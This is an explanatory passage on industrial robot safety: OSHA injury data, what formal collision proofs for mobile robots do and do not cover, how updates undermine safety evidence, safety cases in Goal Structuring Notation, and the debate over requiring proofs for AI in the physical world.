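In *Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, which led mainly to finger amputations and to fractures of the head and torso. The 23 accidents with mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures.

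In 2016, a production line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts manufacturer in Alabama, and workers entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. According to the US Department of Labor, the robot restarted abruptly and fatally crushed a 20-year-old woman.

A collision proof can cover some unexpected starts. In the mobile-robot model, a stopped robot may move off only if the distance condition holds for every obstacle. If the sensors detect the technician and the monitor checks the command, the robot stays still. The proof does not cover cases where maintenance staff have switched off the sensors, disconnected the monitor or moved a joint directly from a service panel. An arm can also move without any command when someone releases a brake and gravity pulls it down. The usual protection is to disconnect the power, lock the switch and secure anything that could fall.

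Other hazards are outside the model for different reasons:

- During set-up, a technician may have to stand within the arm's reach to teach it a position. ISO has separate requirements for operating modes and for enabling devices, which the technician must hold in a certain position for the robot to move.
- A gripper can drop a part. The proof covers the robot's path, and sometimes the held object, but not the path of an object that has slipped out.
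- Workers sometimes bypass a guard or tape over a sensor to keep production going. The theorem then rests on a measurement that the robot no longer receives.

In the years the American figures cover, most industrial arms worked behind fences, so the remaining accidents tended to happen when someone went inside. The figures therefore do not show that collisions in normal operation would be rare without fences. If factories remove the fences and rely on learned components and safety filters, more of the risk will arise in the situations that a collision proof describes.

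### What an update does to the proof

The safety evidence for a robot applies to a particular version of its software, hardware and surroundings. The examples below use the carrier from the passive-safety proof, travelling at 1 m/s.

| Change | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Retrain a controller whose commands a monitor checks | The envelope proof still holds. The robot may stop more often or do its job less well. |
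| Retrain a network that engineers verified directly | Engineers have to verify the new weights. |
| Retrain a person detector | The old error bounds and miss rates no longer apply. |
| Install a camera driver that lengthens the control cycle from 0.10 s to 0.12 s | The distance needed to accelerate rises from 1.45 m to 1.53 m. |
| Fit a heavier gripper that reduces braking to 80% | The distance rises to 1.74 m. |
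| Move a rack so that it hides a crossing | The robot may no longer detect people early enough. |

A company might install the new camera driver without telling the safety engineer, since the driver has nothing to do with braking. The theorem still holds for the new value, but the monitor on the carrier uses the old one until someone changes it, so the carrier accelerates when it is 8 cm too close.

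A robot that keeps learning in operation causes the same problem continuously. TR 5469 warns that its behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested. A monitor guards against this drift in a learned controller, but a proof that depends on a learned detector has no comparable safeguard.

EU law may also shift responsibility after an update. Under the Machinery Regulation, even a purely digital change to a machine in use can count as a substantial modification. The main conditions are that the manufacturer did not plan for the change, that it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that it requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A factory could take on these duties if it fine-tunes a purchased detector and uses it to let the robot move faster.

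### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It gives the proof, the hardware calculation and the site tests a place in one document. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe the widely used Goal Structuring Notation, which represents the argument as a diagram. For the carrier, its main elements could look like this:

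| Element | Carrier example |
|---|---|
| Goal: a claim to establish | The moving carrier does not hit anyone in hall 3. |
| Context: where the claim applies | automatic operation on a dry floor, with loads up to 500 kg |
| Strategy: how to divide the claim | separate arguments about motion, sensing, software and hardware |
| Assumption: something taken as true | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. |
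| Justification: why a choice is acceptable | speed measurements in hall 3 and a ban on running |
| Solution: a reference to evidence | passive-safety proof, stopping tests, scanner certificate, failure-rate calculation |

The passive-safety theorem supports only the argument about motion. A reviewer who accepts the theorem can still reject the safety case because the speed measurements come from the day shift and people hurry more at night. This problem is easier to notice in the diagram, which shows the speed assumption as a separate element, than in the proof, where it is just the symbol V.

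Wei and colleagues built a safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle. They modelled its safety controller in RoboChart, a graphical language that describes robot software as states and the transitions between them. They then used the proof assistant Isabelle to produce formal evidence about the model and linked the safety case to that evidence. They insist that proving properties of a model is never enough for a real system, so the case also needs an argument that the model matches the actual software and hardware.

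Keeping such a case up to date takes a lot of work. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, point out that engineers usually run the verification separately and then refer to the result. If the software changes and nobody repeats the verification, the safety case cites a proof about an earlier version. Their method connects the steps:

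1. An engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English, using a template.
2. A program translates it into a formal statement.
3. A suitable tool, either a model checker or a theorem prover, tests the statement against the RoboChart model.
4. Another program enters the result in the safety case.

One of their case studies is a robot that removes screws and adapts its behaviour when it finds a new type. After a change to the software model, the computer can repeat the checks and update the case, but a person still has to handle changes to the requirements. The method suits questions such as whether the software can get stuck between two states. RoboChart represents time in separate steps, so proving a braking distance would still require a proof about continuous motion, such as one in dL.

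### Should AI in the physical world need a proof?

Some researchers want proofs to become a normal condition for using powerful AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm, and the world model may include uncertainty.

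The passive-safety proof has the same structure on a small scale. Its world model contains the equations of motion and the maximum speed of people, its specification is that a moving robot touches nobody, and its verifier is KeYmaera X. Supporters can cite the second highway network by Prebet and colleagues, which passed its tests despite having thousands of unsafe regions.

Critics reply that the difficulty is the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that a mathematical proof gives guarantees about symbols, not about the world. Many serious threats from AI involve biology or human behaviour, which Dickson considers far too complex to model accurately enough. Guarantees about a physical machine would also require repeated inspection, since the machine and its surroundings can change after the proof.

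Robot experiments support part of this criticism. The simulated car in the study by Bohrer and colleagues often moved in ways that the model used in its proof did not allow, and the arm using Wilkinson and colleagues' filter still collided when the theorem's assumptions failed. Both results come from simulators, which are simpler than a factory.

A world model does not have to be accurate in every respect, though. The passive-safety model assumes only a maximum speed for people, which describes human behaviour poorly but is a useful basis for a braking rule, because a collision depends on a few measurable quantities. Dickson's objection is much harder to answer when the requirement is that an AI system never cause harm of any kind, because no such short list of quantities covers every kind of harm.

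Inspection is also less of an obstacle in a factory than in the cases that worry Dickson most. A plant can test a carrier's brakes every month, control who enters the hall and stop the machine after a suspicious reading. Nobody can inspect and control the whole environment of an AI system that operates on the open internet.

A law that required a proof for every learned component would bar learned person detectors from safety functions, because their task has no formal specification. That could make some workplaces less safe, such as those where a camera finds people a scanner cannot detect. A narrower rule could require a proof for the logic that decides when a robot must brake, and a measured failure rate for the detector and the hardware. Mitsch and colleagues published such a proof for mobile robots in 2016.
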